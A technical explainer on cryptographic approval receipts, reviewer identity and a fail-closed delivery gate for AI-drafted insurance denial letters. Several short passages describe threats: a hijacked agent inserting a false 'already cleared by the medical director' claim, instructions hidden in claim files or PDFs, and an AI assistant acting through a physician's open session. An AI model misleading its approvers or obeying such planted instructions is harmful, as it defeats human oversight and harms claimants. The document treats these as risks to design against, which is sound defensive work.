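When two people must approve, each signs a separate context containing the same action hash. On its own, this would let someone combine approvals from two failed reviews. Suppose a letter needs approval from a physician and a policy specialist. On Monday the physician approves it and the specialist refuses. On Tuesday the insurer submits the same action object to a different physician and specialist, and only the specialist approves. Monday's physician signature and Tuesday's specialist signature would then make a valid pair,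 although the letter failed both reviews. The draft prevents this with another random value, which is the same in every context of one attempt and new for each attempt. The software that collects the signatures may not choose this value.

The draft has no field for the reviewer's reason, and it stores roles in the directory of approvers, not in the context. It does have an optional field for why the software asked a person to decide. Its values are the five tests discussed earlier (irreversibility, size, uncertainty, novelty and lack of authority) and a sixth value for when a fixed rule required approval. The AI system may add a statement of up to 280 characters. Schrock requires the signing software to mark this statement as an unverified claim, because a hijacked agent could use it to mislead the approver, for example by writing "already cleared by the medical director".

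The insurer can put the physician's reason, her role, and the model and input references in a separate note, and include the note's digest in the action object, as with `review_note` above. The physician has to write the note before the software can build the action object, so the request comes only seconds before the signature. If the insurer wants to know how long she spent on the letter, it has to separately record when she opened the letter.

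### Choosing which file to hash

The AI system produces text, the insurer's software merges it with a template, and the claimant gets a PDF. If the insurer hashes only the text, a faulty template could add the wrong appeal deadline after approval without changing the digest. If the insurer hashes the PDF, regenerating the file will often change the digest even when the wording is the same, because PDF software commonly stores the creation time in the file.

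The PDF is the better choice because it is what the insurer sends. The software should create it once, before the physician signs, and keep that file for delivery. Recording the digest of the AI's text is still useful because it helps show whether an error came from the model or the template. If an outside mailing house converts the PDF to its own print format, the receipt covers the PDF it received but not the page it mails.

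Each attachment needs its own digest unless the insurer merges everything into one PDF. Links are easier to overlook. If the letter links to an appeal form on the insurer's website, the digest covers the form's address but not its content, which can change the next day. The insurer should attach the form if the claimant's rights depend on it.

### Edits during the review

When the physician corrects the date, the software has to produce a new PDF and show it to her before she signs. It should compute the new digest from the file on her screen. If it uses whatever version is in the database when she clicks, she could unknowingly sign a change that a colleague saved a minute earlier.

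Two digests show that the draft and the approved letter differ, but not how, so the insurer has to keep both files to show what she changed. Binkyte and colleagues include traces of human editing in the minimum contents of their record, so that readers can distinguish the AI's text from the authors' final decisions.

Edits also complicate separation of duties, the rule that whoever produced or requested an output may not approve it. Schrock's draft forbids the initiator of an action from approving it. The action object for claim A-17 lists the AI system as the initiator, so the physician may sign even after editing the output. That is reasonable if she corrected a date. But if she rewrote the medical reasoning, she is approving her own text, and the record doesn't show it. The insurer could require a colleague's approval when an edit changes the treatment, the decision or the grounds for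 it.

### Digests of guessable personal data

Although a digest can't be reversed, anyone can guess the data and check whether its digest matches. A computer that tries 10 million digests a second could check all of the about 36,500 possible dates of birth in a century in under 4 milliseconds, and every nine-digit membership number in 100 seconds.

The usual remedy is a salt, a long random value that the software combines with the data before hashing:

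```
h = SHA-256(salt, recipient's address)
```

An outsider who doesn't know the salt can no longer test guesses. Schrock allows salted digests for sensitive values if the system that carries out the action can recompute them, so the insurer's mail software needs the salt. The insurer should leave the salt out of the receipt and give it only to people who must check the address, such as an auditor.

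The letter's digest can also reveal which treatment the insurer refused. Refusal letters follow templates, so someone who knows a claimant's name, address and claim number could generate the letter for each of 500 treatments and see which one has the same digest. Details such as the PDF's creation time make this harder, but not reliably. The insurer can prevent it by including a long random reference number in every letter. Because that number is in the file, anyone who has the file can recompute the digest without a separate salt.

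The `reason` field needs more care, because "normal stress test" is medical information that anyone can read. The insurer can't delete it from the receipt without breaking the signature. If outsiders will see the receipt, the physician should sign a salted digest of the reason, and the insurer should store the text elsewhere.

### Recording rejections

An insurer that saves only approvals could show a rejected letter to one physician after another until one approves it, and the final receipt would look like any other. In Schrock's design, a signed refusal permanently ends that attempt. Before accepting an approval, the insurer should also search the claim number for earlier refusals, because changing even one comma in the letter changes its digest.

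The word "denied" has to be part of what the physician signs. The draft describes a refusal as a signature over the context's digest with a "denied" envelope, but its section on signatures only gives an example of an approval. If a programmer put the label outside the signed data, someone could remove it and present the refusal as an approval.

Sometimes the approval request for a letter expires before the physician answers. The draft treats this as a separate final state. The insurer should record these cases too, but as events in its software rather than as the physician's decisions.

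### What the reviewer saw

The physician signs a digest she can't read, so she relies on the software to show her the matching letter. Schrock requires signing software to generate its display from the exact action object it hashed, never from a separate description. This works for a payment because the object contains the amount. For the insurer's letter, the object contains a digest instead of the text, so the display would show her an unreadable string. The software therefore also has to fetch the PDF, compute its digest, check that it matches the one in the action object, and display that same file.

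An ordinary receipt doesn't show whether the software did this. Early revisions of the draft claimed that a receipt proves the display was faithful, but revision 10 removed that claim. Schrock credits Arun Thallapelly, who wrote a related draft, with noticing that nobody can verify the display afterwards unless the evidence covers what the software displayed.

Revision 10 introduced an optional check called presentation binding. The signing software computes a digest of what it displays and includes it in the context, so the physician's signature covers it. In one version of the check, the verifier regenerates the display from the action object and compares the digests. It also uses a key it already trusts to verify a signature from the signing software. An approval fails if there is no evidence of the display, if the digests don't match, or if the evidence comes from an untrusted source.

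Regenerating the display is harder for a PDF than for a payment, because different viewers can draw the same page differently. The insurer could convert each page to an image, hash the images and show the images to the physician. But white text on a white background would still be in the PDF, and she wouldn't see it. Sending the claimant the images instead of the PDF would remove the hidden text, but a blind claimant's screen reader would have no text to read.

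Schrock acknowledges that presentation binding doesn't prove that the screen showed the right pixels or that the approver understood them. Someone who controls the device can still deceive the approver. For the most important actions, the draft therefore requires a second display that the approval system's operator doesn't control. For example, the insurer's mail system could send the treatment and the decision to the physician's phone. If the phone shows that the insurer will pay for the scan but the letter refuses it, she knows something is wrong.

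### The payment rule

European banks already have to tie a customer's approval to what the customer saw. Article 5 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) calls this dynamic linking. When the rule applies to an online payment, the bank must tell the payer the amount and the payee. The payer's approval generates an authentication code specific to both, and changing either invalidates the code. Under Article 4, the bank may accept a code only once, which serves the same purpose as the nonce in a receipt.

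The bank must also protect the authenticity and integrity of the information it displays, from when the code is generated until it is used. This is stricter than the EMILIA draft, in which evidence of the display is optional unless the organisation relying on the approval requires it. But the regulation doesn't prescribe a technical solution, and the European Banking Authority (EBA) has said that the payer's device needn't compute the code. A bank could therefore comply with a code that only the bank can check, unlike a digital signature, which an outsider can check.

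For a batch of payments, the code must be specific to the total amount and to the payees. Read literally, this rule wouldn't catch a swap of two payees' amounts, such as €100 and €900. If the insurer lets physicians sign several letters at once, they should sign a list that pairs each letter's digest with its recipient.

Dynamic linking is practical because a customer can check an amount and a payee on a phone screen in seconds. A page of medical reasoning is too long to check that way. The rule also does little for a customer whom a fraudster has persuaded to pay, since the customer sees the correct details and approves them. The EU is addressing that problem separately. According to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue*, the Council of the EU adopted a package of new payment rules on 29 October, and the regulation's measures will apply 18 to 21 months after publication. The Portugal Brief's *Victims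 of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee approved the rules on 1 December and that the final vote is due on 14 December. Banks would have to refund customers who were deceived by someone posing as the bank, subject to conditions. The insurer faces a similar problem if a physician reads the right letter and approves it because the claim file contains a forged test result.

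### Signing the AI's side of the record

The physician's signature is weak evidence of which model wrote the draft, because she sees only the text. The system that runs the model is better placed to sign that part of the receipt.

In *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, the deployer's server software signs a record of each output when releasing it. The record contains the output's digest, a nonce, an expiry time and a reference to whatever delegated the task. The AI agent doesn't have the signing key and can't fill in the signed fields. A malicious instruction in a claim file might therefore change the letter, but not the record of which deployer released it.

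The design also covers handovers between organisations. If the insurer's agent hands a claim to another company's agent, both organisations sign. If only the receiving company signed, a thief with its key could falsely claim that the insurer had delegated a task. The extra signatures add little time. In a test with a small local model, a task averaged 813 milliseconds with them and 771 without any signed records. However, the prototype writes its JSON in its own fixed form rather than the standard one that Schrock uses, so other software might compute a different digest from the same record.

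*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes stronger evidence about the model. A funding agency wants to hide its scoring rubric from applicants, who might tailor their proposals to it, but also to prove that it used the rubric it had declared. The model runs in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a computer that even the machine's operator can't read. The processor signs a digest of the model, rubric and prompt, which an auditor can compare with the approved digests the agency published beforehand.

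The bundle also contains the AI's evaluation, a timestamp from an outside authority, and separate digests of the application file as submitted and the cleaned-up text that the model read. Both digests are useful because applicants can hide instructions in a PDF. The software removes hidden content and notes in the bundle anything suspicious it finds. Claim files can also contain hidden instructions, so the insurer's `inputs` field could cover both versions too.

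The designs require trust in different parties. *Attesting Outputs* relies on the deployer's software, so a dishonest deployer could sign a record with the wrong system identifier. Bicakci's design would expose a substituted model, but the auditor has to trust the processor's manufacturer and whoever maintains the list of approved digests. Bicakci describes an architecture but doesn't measure its overhead. Signed output records are probably enough for the insurer unless claimants or regulators have reason to doubt that the insurer used the model it declared.

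Neither design includes a reviewer's signature on the output. In Bicakci's proposal, a human panel sees the AI's evaluation and the original application, makes the funding decision and logs any disagreement with the scores. The agency records that decision separately so that nobody mistakes the AI's score for the panel's judgment. But if the panel's record doesn't identify the bundle, the agency could later pair the decision with a different evaluation. The panel should therefore sign a record that contains the bundle's digest. The insurer can do the same by adding the digest of a signed output record to its receipt. Without that digest, the receipt's `model` field is only the insurer's own statement.

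## Tying the receipt to an identified reviewer

The receipt for claim A-17 lists its reviewer as `physician-0381`. To connect that label to a particular cardiologist, an outsider has to rely on checks that mostly happened before she saw the letter. Someone had to establish who she was, give her a key and confirm that she could decide such claims. The signature verifies even if they did this carelessly.

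The most useful public guidance on these checks is NIST's digital identity guidelines, SP 800-63. NIST finalized the fourth revision in July 2025. The guidelines don't bind a private insurer, but it can use their assurance levels.

### Proving who the reviewer is

Identity proofing establishes that an applicant is the real person they claim to be. NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements* defines three levels of assurance and grades evidence as fair, strong or superior. An employee card can be fair evidence, while a passport with a chip is superior because software can check the issuer's digital signature.

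| Level | Evidence | How the check works |
|---|---|---|
| IAL1 | One piece, which may be only fair | Remote or in person; returning a code sent to a confirmed address can be enough |
| IAL2 | One fair and one strong, two strong, or one superior | Remote or in person, with a stronger link to the applicant, such as a face comparison |
| IAL3 | Same as IAL2 | In person or at a supervised kiosk; the organisation also keeps a biometric sample |

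At IAL2 an applicant can also prove their identity with a code posted to their home, although NIST warns that relatives and close associates can intercept it. An employer can avoid that problem by meeting the physician. The biometric sample collected at IAL3 makes it easier to confirm, years later, that someone asking for a replacement key is the person who originally enrolled, but the insurer then has to protect a file of its physicians' faces or fingerprints. In-person identity proofing at IAL2 seems sufficient for refusal letters.

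### Enrolling the key

An impostor can pose as a real physician without a forged passport by attaching their own key to the physician's account. Sakimura (2025), in *On NIST SP800-63-4 and the Binding Level of Assurance and account hijack*, examines how authenticators are attached to accounts, which NIST calls authenticator binding. An authenticator is whatever a person uses to prove control of an account, such as a password or a security key. NIST splits the requirements for binding between its volumes on identity proofing and authentication, so a builder who reads only one will miss some of them.

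If the physician gets her key in a separate session from the identity check, the insurer has to use a code or a biometric comparison to confirm that the same person has come back. W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026) gives the example of an employer that mails a preconfigured security key and sends a temporary PIN by another route. Someone who steals the parcel can't use the key without the PIN.

Adding a key later is riskier because the request may come from someone who has taken over the account. NIST generally requires the person to log in at the new key's assurance level before adding it, or at the account's highest level if that is lower. The organisation must also notify them of the new key through a separate channel. A code for linking a new device works only once and for at most 10 minutes.

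Replacing a lost key requires the same care. If the insurer's help desk will register a new key after only a phone call, an attacker can bypass all the other checks. NIST recommends encouraging each person to keep at least two authenticators, which makes calls about lost keys rarer.

### Authenticating at the moment of approval

NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels* also come in three grades. AAL1 accepts a password alone. AAL2 requires two different factors, such as a password and a device. AAL3 requires a private key that can't leave its hardware, together with a PIN, password or biometric, and the login must resist phishing. Synced passkeys are allowed at AAL2 but not at AAL3, because they copy the private key between a person's devices.

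These levels describe how a user logs in, but even at AAL3 a session may last 12 hours, with a recommended limit of 15 minutes without activity. A physician could log in properly at 9 a.m. and leave her desk, and a colleague could approve three letters on her computer before the session locked. She therefore has to authenticate for each letter.

WebAuthn, the W3C standard for signing in with a device key, can tie the receipt to an identified reviewer. At registration, the reviewer's device creates a key pair for one website and sends the site only the public key. When she later signs in, the site sends a challenge, normally a random value, and the device signs it after she touches a sensor or enters a PIN. Schrock requires the challenge to be *c*, the digest of the authorization context, so the same gesture approves one particular letter.

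The device doesn't sign *c* by itself, as the simplified formula for the receipt suggested. It signs a package:

```
client data = {challenge: c, website address, ...}
s = sign(private key, device data + SHA-256(client data))
```

The insurer must store the client data and device data with the receipt, or nobody will be able to check the signature. A post on the blog self issued lists a raw signing extension among the next steps for WebAuthn. That extension would presumably remove this wrapping.

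The device data include a flag showing whether the device checked a PIN or biometric. W3C's sample registration code sets this check to "preferred", which is also the default, so a programmer who copies the code may accept signatures from anyone who can touch the key. Schrock requires the check, and the verifier has to reject a signature if the flag isn't set.

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) recommend PINs of at least six characters and allow no more than 10 wrong attempts in a row. Within that limit, a thief guessing a random six-digit PIN would succeed about once in 100,000 thefts. A fingerprint doesn't conclusively identify the reviewer, because many phones accept fingerprints from several people and the signature doesn't show whose finger was used.

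NIST has also stopped accepting phone prompts that ask people to compare two codes and tap "approve". People tapped without comparing, and attackers exploited this by sending requests until someone approved one. People now have to transfer the code from one device to the other. An insurer that designs its approval screen around a single large button should expect similar behaviour from its reviewers.

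### Checking the licence and removing access

Identity proofing confirms who the applicant is, but not that she may practise medicine. The insurer has to look up her licence with the state medical board and separately establish which clinical issues she is competent to judge. The licence can expire or be suspended, so the insurer should repeat the lookup regularly and have the system stop accepting her approvals when the licence on record expires.

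When a reviewer leaves, loses a device or no longer qualifies, NIST requires prompt invalidation of the affected authenticators. NIST considers failing to block a stolen authenticator usually worse than blocking a valid one by mistake. The same applies to the insurer, provided another physician can meet the legal deadlines for decisions.

The insurer should mark the physician's entry as ended rather than delete it, because outsiders still need her public key to check old receipts. In Schrock's design, the verifier looks for the key that was valid when the approval request was issued. An offline check can't detect that the insurer revoked the key an hour ago, so the system that sends letters needs the current list.

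### Who holds the key

The platform is whoever runs the approval software, either the insurer's own IT department or an outside vendor. Schrock sorts keys into three classes by who holds them, and the holder determines what a dishonest platform could forge.

| Where the key is | Approvals the platform could forge | Other ways to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Class A: on the physician's phone or security key, unlocked by fingerprint or PIN | None with her key | Show her the wrong letter, or never send her the request |
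| Class B: in software on her computer or phone | None, unless the platform can reach that software | Same as class A |
| Class C: on the platform's servers | Any letter, in any physician's name | Hardly needs any |

Schrock claims that the platform can't forge the approver's signature, whether the approver uses a device key or a software key. That guarantee is weaker for software keys. If the platform also supplies the app that stores the key, an update could make the app sign without asking the physician. Malware on her computer might also copy the key, and she might not notice for months.

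With a platform-held key, the physician logs in and the platform signs for her. The digital signature is mathematically valid, but it is only the platform's statement that she approved. Schrock includes this class to describe older systems, advises against it for new ones and requires a label on the receipt. A buyer told that a product has "cryptographically signed approvals" should ask where the private keys are kept.

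The insurer should also check at enrolment that a device key is actually held in hardware. Many authenticators can supply a signed statement, also called an attestation, about their manufacturer and security features. Without this statement, the insurer may not know whether the key is stored in hardware or in a file.

### The reviewer directory

The reviewer directory is the controlled list of who may review what, and with which keys. In Schrock's format, each entry contains an identifier, a public key, its class, start and end dates, and the person's roles.

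Anyone who can add entries to the key directory can forge approvals without breaking any cryptography. A dishonest vendor couldn't use the cardiologist's key, but it could generate a new key, list it under her name and sign with that. The forged receipts would pass every check because the verifier relies on the directory to determine which keys are hers.

Schrock requires the organisation, not the platform, to sign the directory with its own key. If the platform runs the directory, each new entry also needs a signature from one of the organisation's administrators or from a group of already enrolled approvers. Verifiers must treat a directory signed only by the platform as no better than platform-held keys, even if every physician has a security key. Schrock acknowledges that the reference software doesn't yet apply this rule, so a deployer that relies on the software has to test for platform-only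 signing.

This protects the insurer from its vendor. It does little for a claimant who suspects the insurer, because the insurer controls the directory key and could enrol a physician who doesn't exist. Including the physician's licence number in the directory entry would help, since the claimant could look it up. The insurer could also regularly send each physician a list of everything signed in her name, through a channel the platform doesn't control. The forged transcripts in *Arbuckle v Tanner* came to light when someone asked the transcriber, but a list would let a physician notice forgeries herself without waiting for a lawsuit.

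### European qualified signatures

Another remedy is to have an independent company vouch for the physician's identity. The European Union's eIDAS Regulation creates a market for this. It defines an advanced electronic signature as one that identifies the signer, reveals later changes to the data, and uses a key that the signer can, with a high level of confidence, keep under their sole control. A qualified signature must also use a certified device and a certificate from a supervised provider.

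A qualified signature has the same legal effect as a handwritten one throughout the EU. EU courts can't reject other electronic signatures just because they are electronic or not qualified, so a receipt signed with an ordinary device key is still admissible, though the insurer would probably have to do more to prove whose key it was. The California insurer gets no direct benefit from the EU rule.

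The provider may hold the signer's key on its own servers, which looks like the arrangement Schrock discourages, but the provider isn't a party to the insurer's dispute with the claimant. Articles 13 and 20, which appear in Osborne Clarke's *eIDAS-Regulation and Digital Omnibus* (2025), require an audit at least every 24 months and presume that a qualified provider was at fault if its breach of the rules causes damage, unless it proves otherwise. These requirements are a much stronger reason to trust a remote key than a vendor's assurance.

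Revoking a qualified certificate may be slower than revoking a credential in the insurer's own directory, because the provider may publish the revocation up to 24 hours after receiving the request. The insurer should therefore block a stolen credential on its own list immediately. A qualified certificate needn't state the holder's profession, and a qualified signature doesn't prove that the screen showed the right letter.

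The cost depends on the provider and the volume. At an assumed €0.20 per signature, 400 letters a day would cost €80, or about €20,000 over 250 working days. The EU's digital identity wallets must offer individuals free qualified signatures, but member states may limit these to non-professional purposes. The Cloud Signature Consortium's *The EU digital identity wallet* (2024) says the law doesn't make clear what counts as professional. Approving letters for an employer almost certainly counts, so a European insurer should expect to pay.

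### Shared, borrowed and duplicate identities

Each reviewer needs their own account and key, plus a spare key so that anyone who forgets theirs doesn't borrow a colleague's. If six physicians share the login "medical-review", the receipts can show only that one of them, or someone else who knew the password, approved a letter, and a later investigation can't reliably determine who it was.

Delegated sign-off often starts innocently, when a busy physician gives an assistant her PIN. The insurer can give the assistant a separate role for preparing letters but not approving them. If another qualified person may approve letters in the physician's place, the delegation should be explicit. Under Schrock's rules, a delegate can approve only what both the delegation and the original approver's own authority cover. If a physician who may decide heart claims delegates "all scans" to a colleague, the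 colleague can approve refusals of heart scans but not of knee scans. Schrock recommends that a chain of delegation have no more than two links, each signed. The reference software doesn't yet check delegations either.

One person with two identities can defeat a rule that requires two approvers. The second identity may come from fraud, or from an insurer enrolling a physician again after she changed her surname. The insurer should compare licence and employee numbers before adding anyone, and count approvals by person instead of by account. Schrock reports a machine-checked proof that no human can fill two approval slots, but the formal models don't cover the directory, so the proof doesn't rule out one person approving twice under two directory entries.

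### Software acting through an open session

Each approval should require a deliberate physical action that software on the reviewer's computer can't perform, such as pressing the button on a security key. NIST calls this authentication intent and requires it at AAL3. A face scan may need to be paired with a button press, because a camera can capture someone's face while they are doing something else.

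Without such an action, any program that can act within the physician's logged-in session, such as malware or an AI assistant she has allowed to use her browser, might be able to record an approval as hers. Schrock notes that malicious instructions can change what an AI agent proposes, but not what a person approves on their own hardware. The physician still has to look at the letter before pressing the button.

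### Separation of duties and several approvers

Separation of duties should cover the directory as well as the letters. Someone who can both enrol reviewers and approve refusals could invent a second approver whenever the rules required one. The insurer should give these jobs to different people and require two people for each change to the directory.

For the most serious outputs, the insurer can require several approvals. Requiring approval from both of two physicians is safe, but either one's absence delays it. If each physician is available 90% of the time, independently of the other, both are available only 81% of the time. Requiring any two of three physicians raises this to 97%. It also gives a dishonest physician two possible accomplices instead of one, but having fewer missed deadlines probably justifies that risk.

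Schrock requires the system to refuse the action if any necessary signature is missing, and to take the list of eligible approvers from the current policy. Otherwise, whoever submits the request could choose two friendly reviewers with valid keys. These rules don't prevent two real approvers from colluding, or a manager from pressuring one, but they do leave a signed record of who took part.

### Protecting the reviewer

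A system that reliably identifies reviewers also exposes them. A claimant who was denied coverage for a scan may try to contact the physician at home, and a complete set of receipts shows the physician's employer how often she denies coverage. Where the law requires her name, the denial letter has to include it. Elsewhere, a label such as `physician-0381` is usually enough, with the name kept in a restricted directory. The European Union permits pseudonyms even for qualified signatures, as long as the validation result clearly indicates their use.

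An outsider can guess a hashed name in the same way as a hashed date of birth. Signatrust's *Python SDK*, a software kit for recording AI decisions, keeps the reviewer's details with the customer and sends Signatrust only a SHA-256 hash of them. The details can include a staff number, role, specialty, time of review and note. If the note is blank and an outsider knows the day of the review and has a list of 500 staff with their roles, there are 500 × 86,400 = 43.2 million combinations of person and second to try. A computer testing 10 million a second would try them all in under 5 seconds. A different salt for each receipt would prevent this.

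In Signatrust's example, the reviewer doesn't sign anything. The customer's program sets `human_review` to true and fills in the reviewer's details, so a hospital could name a cardiologist who never saw the case. The hash would still match her details, and she couldn't use the lack of her signature to show that she hadn't reviewed the case, because reviewers don't sign in the first place.

Reliably identifying the reviewer makes it easier to blame her for failures she could hardly have prevented. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares people in this position to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technical system's reputation, even though the operator had limited control over the system.

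Later work supports the concern. In *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*, Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people about hypothetical fatal accidents in which a human and a machine shared control. When only one of them erred, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both erred, participants blamed the machine less. A physician who misses an AI's mistake is in a similar position, although judgments about car accidents may not carry over to insurance. In *Clinicians Risk Becoming "Liability Sinks" for Artificial Intelligence*, Lawton and colleagues (2024) warn that clinicians may be reduced to sense-checking an AI's recommendations while remaining legally accountable for the result.

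A physician who had the file, the time and the authority to reject a letter, but signed it unread, still deserves some of the blame. To distinguish her from a colleague who had 72 seconds per letter, the records have to cover the insurer's conduct too: how many letters it assigned her that day, which documents it showed her, what the AI drafted, and whether she had asked for more time. The insurer should let each physician keep copies of her own receipts and agree with her in writing on who pays for her defence if a claimant sues.

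### Enrolling one cardiologist

The insurer hires the cardiologist who will review claim A-17. Her enrolment could go as follows:

1. **Identity.** She brings her passport to the office. An employee checks its chip electronically, compares her face with the photo and confirms her details against an authoritative source, aiming for IAL2.
2. **Licence.** A second employee finds her in the state medical board's register, records the expiry date and evidence of her specialty, and searches the directory for another entry with her licence number.
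3. **Keys.** At the same meeting she registers two security keys and chooses a PIN that nobody else sees. The software checks that both keys are hardware devices and demands the PIN. She takes one key and locks the other away.
4. **Directory.** An administrator who can't approve letters proposes an entry for each key, and a physician who is already enrolled countersigns it.
5. **Notice.** The insurer writes to her home address to confirm the enrolment, with a number to call if she didn't request it. It also explains where her name will appear and how she can refuse a letter or ask for more time.
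6. **Trial.** She approves one test letter and rejects another. The insurer confirms that both signatures verify and that its live mail system refuses the test approval.

The entry for her everyday key might be:

```
{
  "approver_id": "physician-0381",
  "public_key":  "b64u:pX4k...",
  "key_class":   "A",
  "roles":       ["licensed physician, cardiology, California"],
  "valid_from":  "2026-11-30",
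  "valid_to":    "2027-08-31"
}
```

The end date is the day her licence expires. If she leaves before then, the personnel system notifies the directory administrator, who ends both entries the same day. Pressing the key and entering the PIN might take her 5 seconds a letter, or about 6 minutes a day for 70 letters.

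## Blocking delivery until a valid receipt exists

The cardiologist's signed receipt doesn't stop anyone from sending a different letter or one that nobody approved. To prevent this, the insurer needs a delivery gate, and its effectiveness depends largely on where the insurer puts it.

### Three places for the control

Schrock sorts deployments into three classes by where the check takes place. Applied to the insurer, they look like this:

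| Where the check takes place | What it stops | Who can bypass it |
|---|---|---|
| In the mail system, which sends nothing without a valid approval ("verified execution") | Unapproved letters from anyone who uses the mail system | Whoever controls the mail system |
| In separate software between the AI and the mail system ("gated middleware") | Mistakes by the AI, and instructions hidden in claim files | Whoever can change that software, and anyone else with a login to the mail system |
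| Nowhere; the insurer only keeps receipts ("evidence only") | Nothing | Everyone |

Middleware works only if the AI has no other way to send a letter. If the AI agent holds the mail system's password, it can skip the check. The middleware should therefore hold the password instead, but an old script with a copy of it can still send unapproved letters.

Putting the check in the mail system solves that problem, but a clerk can still get around it by printing the PDF and mailing it by hand. The insurer should list every route a refusal can take to a claimant, including email, post and its website, and either add the check to each route or close it.

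Schrock requires each receipt to declare its class and forbids vendors from advertising a stronger class than the one they deployed, but the reference software doesn't yet write this declaration, and the draft's sample receipt has no field for it. A buyer can find out more by trying to send an unapproved test letter directly through the mail system.

Software companies routinely use gates like this. Google Cloud's Binary Authorization is one for container images, which are packaged programs ready to run. A company can require a signature on an image's digest, and the service verifies the signature before letting the image run. The signer is often an automated build server, but the same mechanism works for a physician signing the digest of a letter.

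### The order of the checks

Suppose the job of mailing the letter on claim A-17 reaches the gate at 9 p.m., an hour before the approval expires. The gate should do the following:

1. **Recompute the digests.** It reads the PDF and attachments into memory, computes their digests and compares them with those the physician approved.
2. **Compare the recipient and the policy version.** The address has to be the one the mail software will use. The policy has to be the one in force now, so if the insurer replaced version 7 of its refusal rules at noon, the morning's approvals no longer count.
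3. **Verify the signature and the reviewer's authority.** The gate gets the physician's public key and role from the current reviewer directory. It gets the list of people who may decide this claim from the current policy, never from whoever submitted the job.
4. **Check the expiry time** against its own clock.
5. **Confirm that nobody has used the receipt before.**
6. **Mark the receipt as used.**
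7. **Send the letter,** using the bytes it read in step 1.

The gate marks the receipt as used only after every other check has passed. If it marked the receipt earlier, a wrong address in the mail job would use up a valid approval, and the physician would have to sign again after someone restored the right address.

Step 7 is easy to get wrong. If the gate checks a file and the mail software then fetches "the current letter for claim A-17" from the database, someone can replace the letter between the check and the fetch. Binary Authorization has the same problem with tags, labels such as "latest" that a developer can move from one image to another. Google Cloud's *Deploy containers (GKE, Distributed Cloud)* therefore tells users to specify an image by its digest, not by a tag. The insurer's mail jobs should likewise specify each letter by its digest.

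### Using each receipt once

Steps 5 and 6 have to happen as a single operation. If the insurer runs two copies of the gate for speed, both could look up the same receipt, find it unused and send the letter. A database can prevent this with one command:

```
UPDATE receipts SET state = 'used'
WHERE id = 'Q7vT...' AND state = 'unused'
```

The database lets only one copy make the change and returns a result to the other showing that it changed nothing. The gate sends the letter only if its own command made the change.

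Suppose a letter needs approval from any two of four physicians, and all four sign. If the gate recorded only each signature's own nonce, someone could send the letter once with the first two signatures and again with the other two. Schrock has the gate record the random value that all four signed contexts share, so once the first pair has released the letter, the second pair cannot release it again.

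The gate could also crash between marking the receipt as used and sending the letter, which would leave the letter unsent. Marking first is still better, because if the gate sent first, a crash could lead to a duplicate, and for a bank transfer that means paying twice. But an unsent refusal can miss a legal deadline, so the insurer needs an alert for receipts that the gate marked as used without confirmation from the mail system. Someone then has to check whether the letter went out before trying again. Schrock's required test cases include a timeout after which the software must not blindly retry.

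All of this works only within one shared list. If the insurer has separate gates for email and post, each with its own list, the same receipt could release the letter once through each. The `audience` field prevents this if the gates have different names and each accepts only approvals addressed to it.

Some formal evidence suggests that the one-time step is necessary. Schrock reports a machine-checked model of the protocol and a version that deliberately omits the step. In that version, the checking software found a sequence of events in which someone replays a receipt. The model assumes perfect signatures and doesn't cover what happens after the gate, so it can't show that a printer prints each letter only once.

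### Satisfied, refused or undetermined

In Schrock's design, the checks have three possible results. "Satisfied" means the approval passed every check, though the insurer may still hold the letter for another reason, such as the claimant withdrawing the claim. "Refused" means something is definitely wrong, such as an altered file or an expired approval. "Undetermined" means the gate couldn't complete a check it needed, usually because another system didn't respond.

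An undetermined result must not release the letter, because it doesn't rule out the problems the gate exists to stop. If the gate released letters whenever the directory was down, someone with a stolen key could get forged approvals through by disconnecting the directory first.

The insurer still needs to distinguish refused letters from undetermined ones because they require different work. A refused letter needs a new approval or an investigation, while an undetermined one usually needs only another attempt a few minutes later, with the same receipt and no effort from the physician. If one check can't finish and another fails, the gate should report a refusal, or staff will keep retrying a letter that can never pass.

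By contrast, Google's Binary Authorization fails open. If the service is unavailable or times out, the platform runs the image anyway and logs the verification result as unknown, according to Google Cloud's *View audit logs for GKE*. Google Cloud also documents how customers can make the gate fail closed for clusters on their own premises, by changing `failurePolicy` from `Ignore` to `Fail`.

Failing open, which means allowing delivery when the check can't run, is defensible for software. If the gate failed closed, a fault in the checking service could stop a company from restarting its own website, and engineers who see the log entry can replace a bad image. But a claimant may have cancelled a scan by the time anyone at the insurer reads the log, so the insurer's gate should fail closed. Because a product may fail open by default, the insurer should test the gate by switching off the directory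 in a trial system.

### Four letters on one evening

The cardiologist approves a letter at 10:42 a.m. At 3 p.m. a clerk corrects a misspelling of the claimant's surname. The new PDF has a different digest, so the gate blocks it. The correction is harmless, but the digest doesn't show whether an edit fixed a surname or changed "not" to "now", so the cardiologist has to approve the new file. That should take her a few seconds if the software highlights the changed word.

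That evening the mail system stops responding after sending 250 of the day's 400 letters, and an operator resubmits the whole batch. The gate blocks the 250 whose receipts it has already marked as used and releases the other 150. If a claimant later reports that a letter never arrived, the insurer can't reuse the receipt. It could ask for a new approval or have a separate rule letting a clerk resend an unaltered letter to the same address.

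Another physician approves a letter at 8:40 a.m., and the insurer withdraws her access at 9:30. The receipt would still pass an offline check, but the gate checks the current directory before the evening run and blocks the letter. Schrock separates whether an approval was acceptable when it was given from whether it can justify a new action now.

This is harsh if the physician retired that morning, because retiring doesn't make her earlier medical judgment worse. But the insurer may have withdrawn her access because someone stole her key, and a thief can write any signing time into a receipt, including 8:40. The gate can't distinguish these cases without an independent record of the signing time. If she had approved 20 letters before losing access, a colleague would need 2 hours to review them again at 6 minutes each.

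The directory stops responding at 8:45 p.m., just before the gate checks the next letter. The result of the check is **undetermined**, so the gate holds the letter. The gate has a copy of the directory from 8 a.m., but that copy still lists the physician who lost her access at 9:30 a.m. The insurer could allow copies up to five minutes old if it accepts that a reviewer's letters might get through for up to five minutes after the reviewer loses access.

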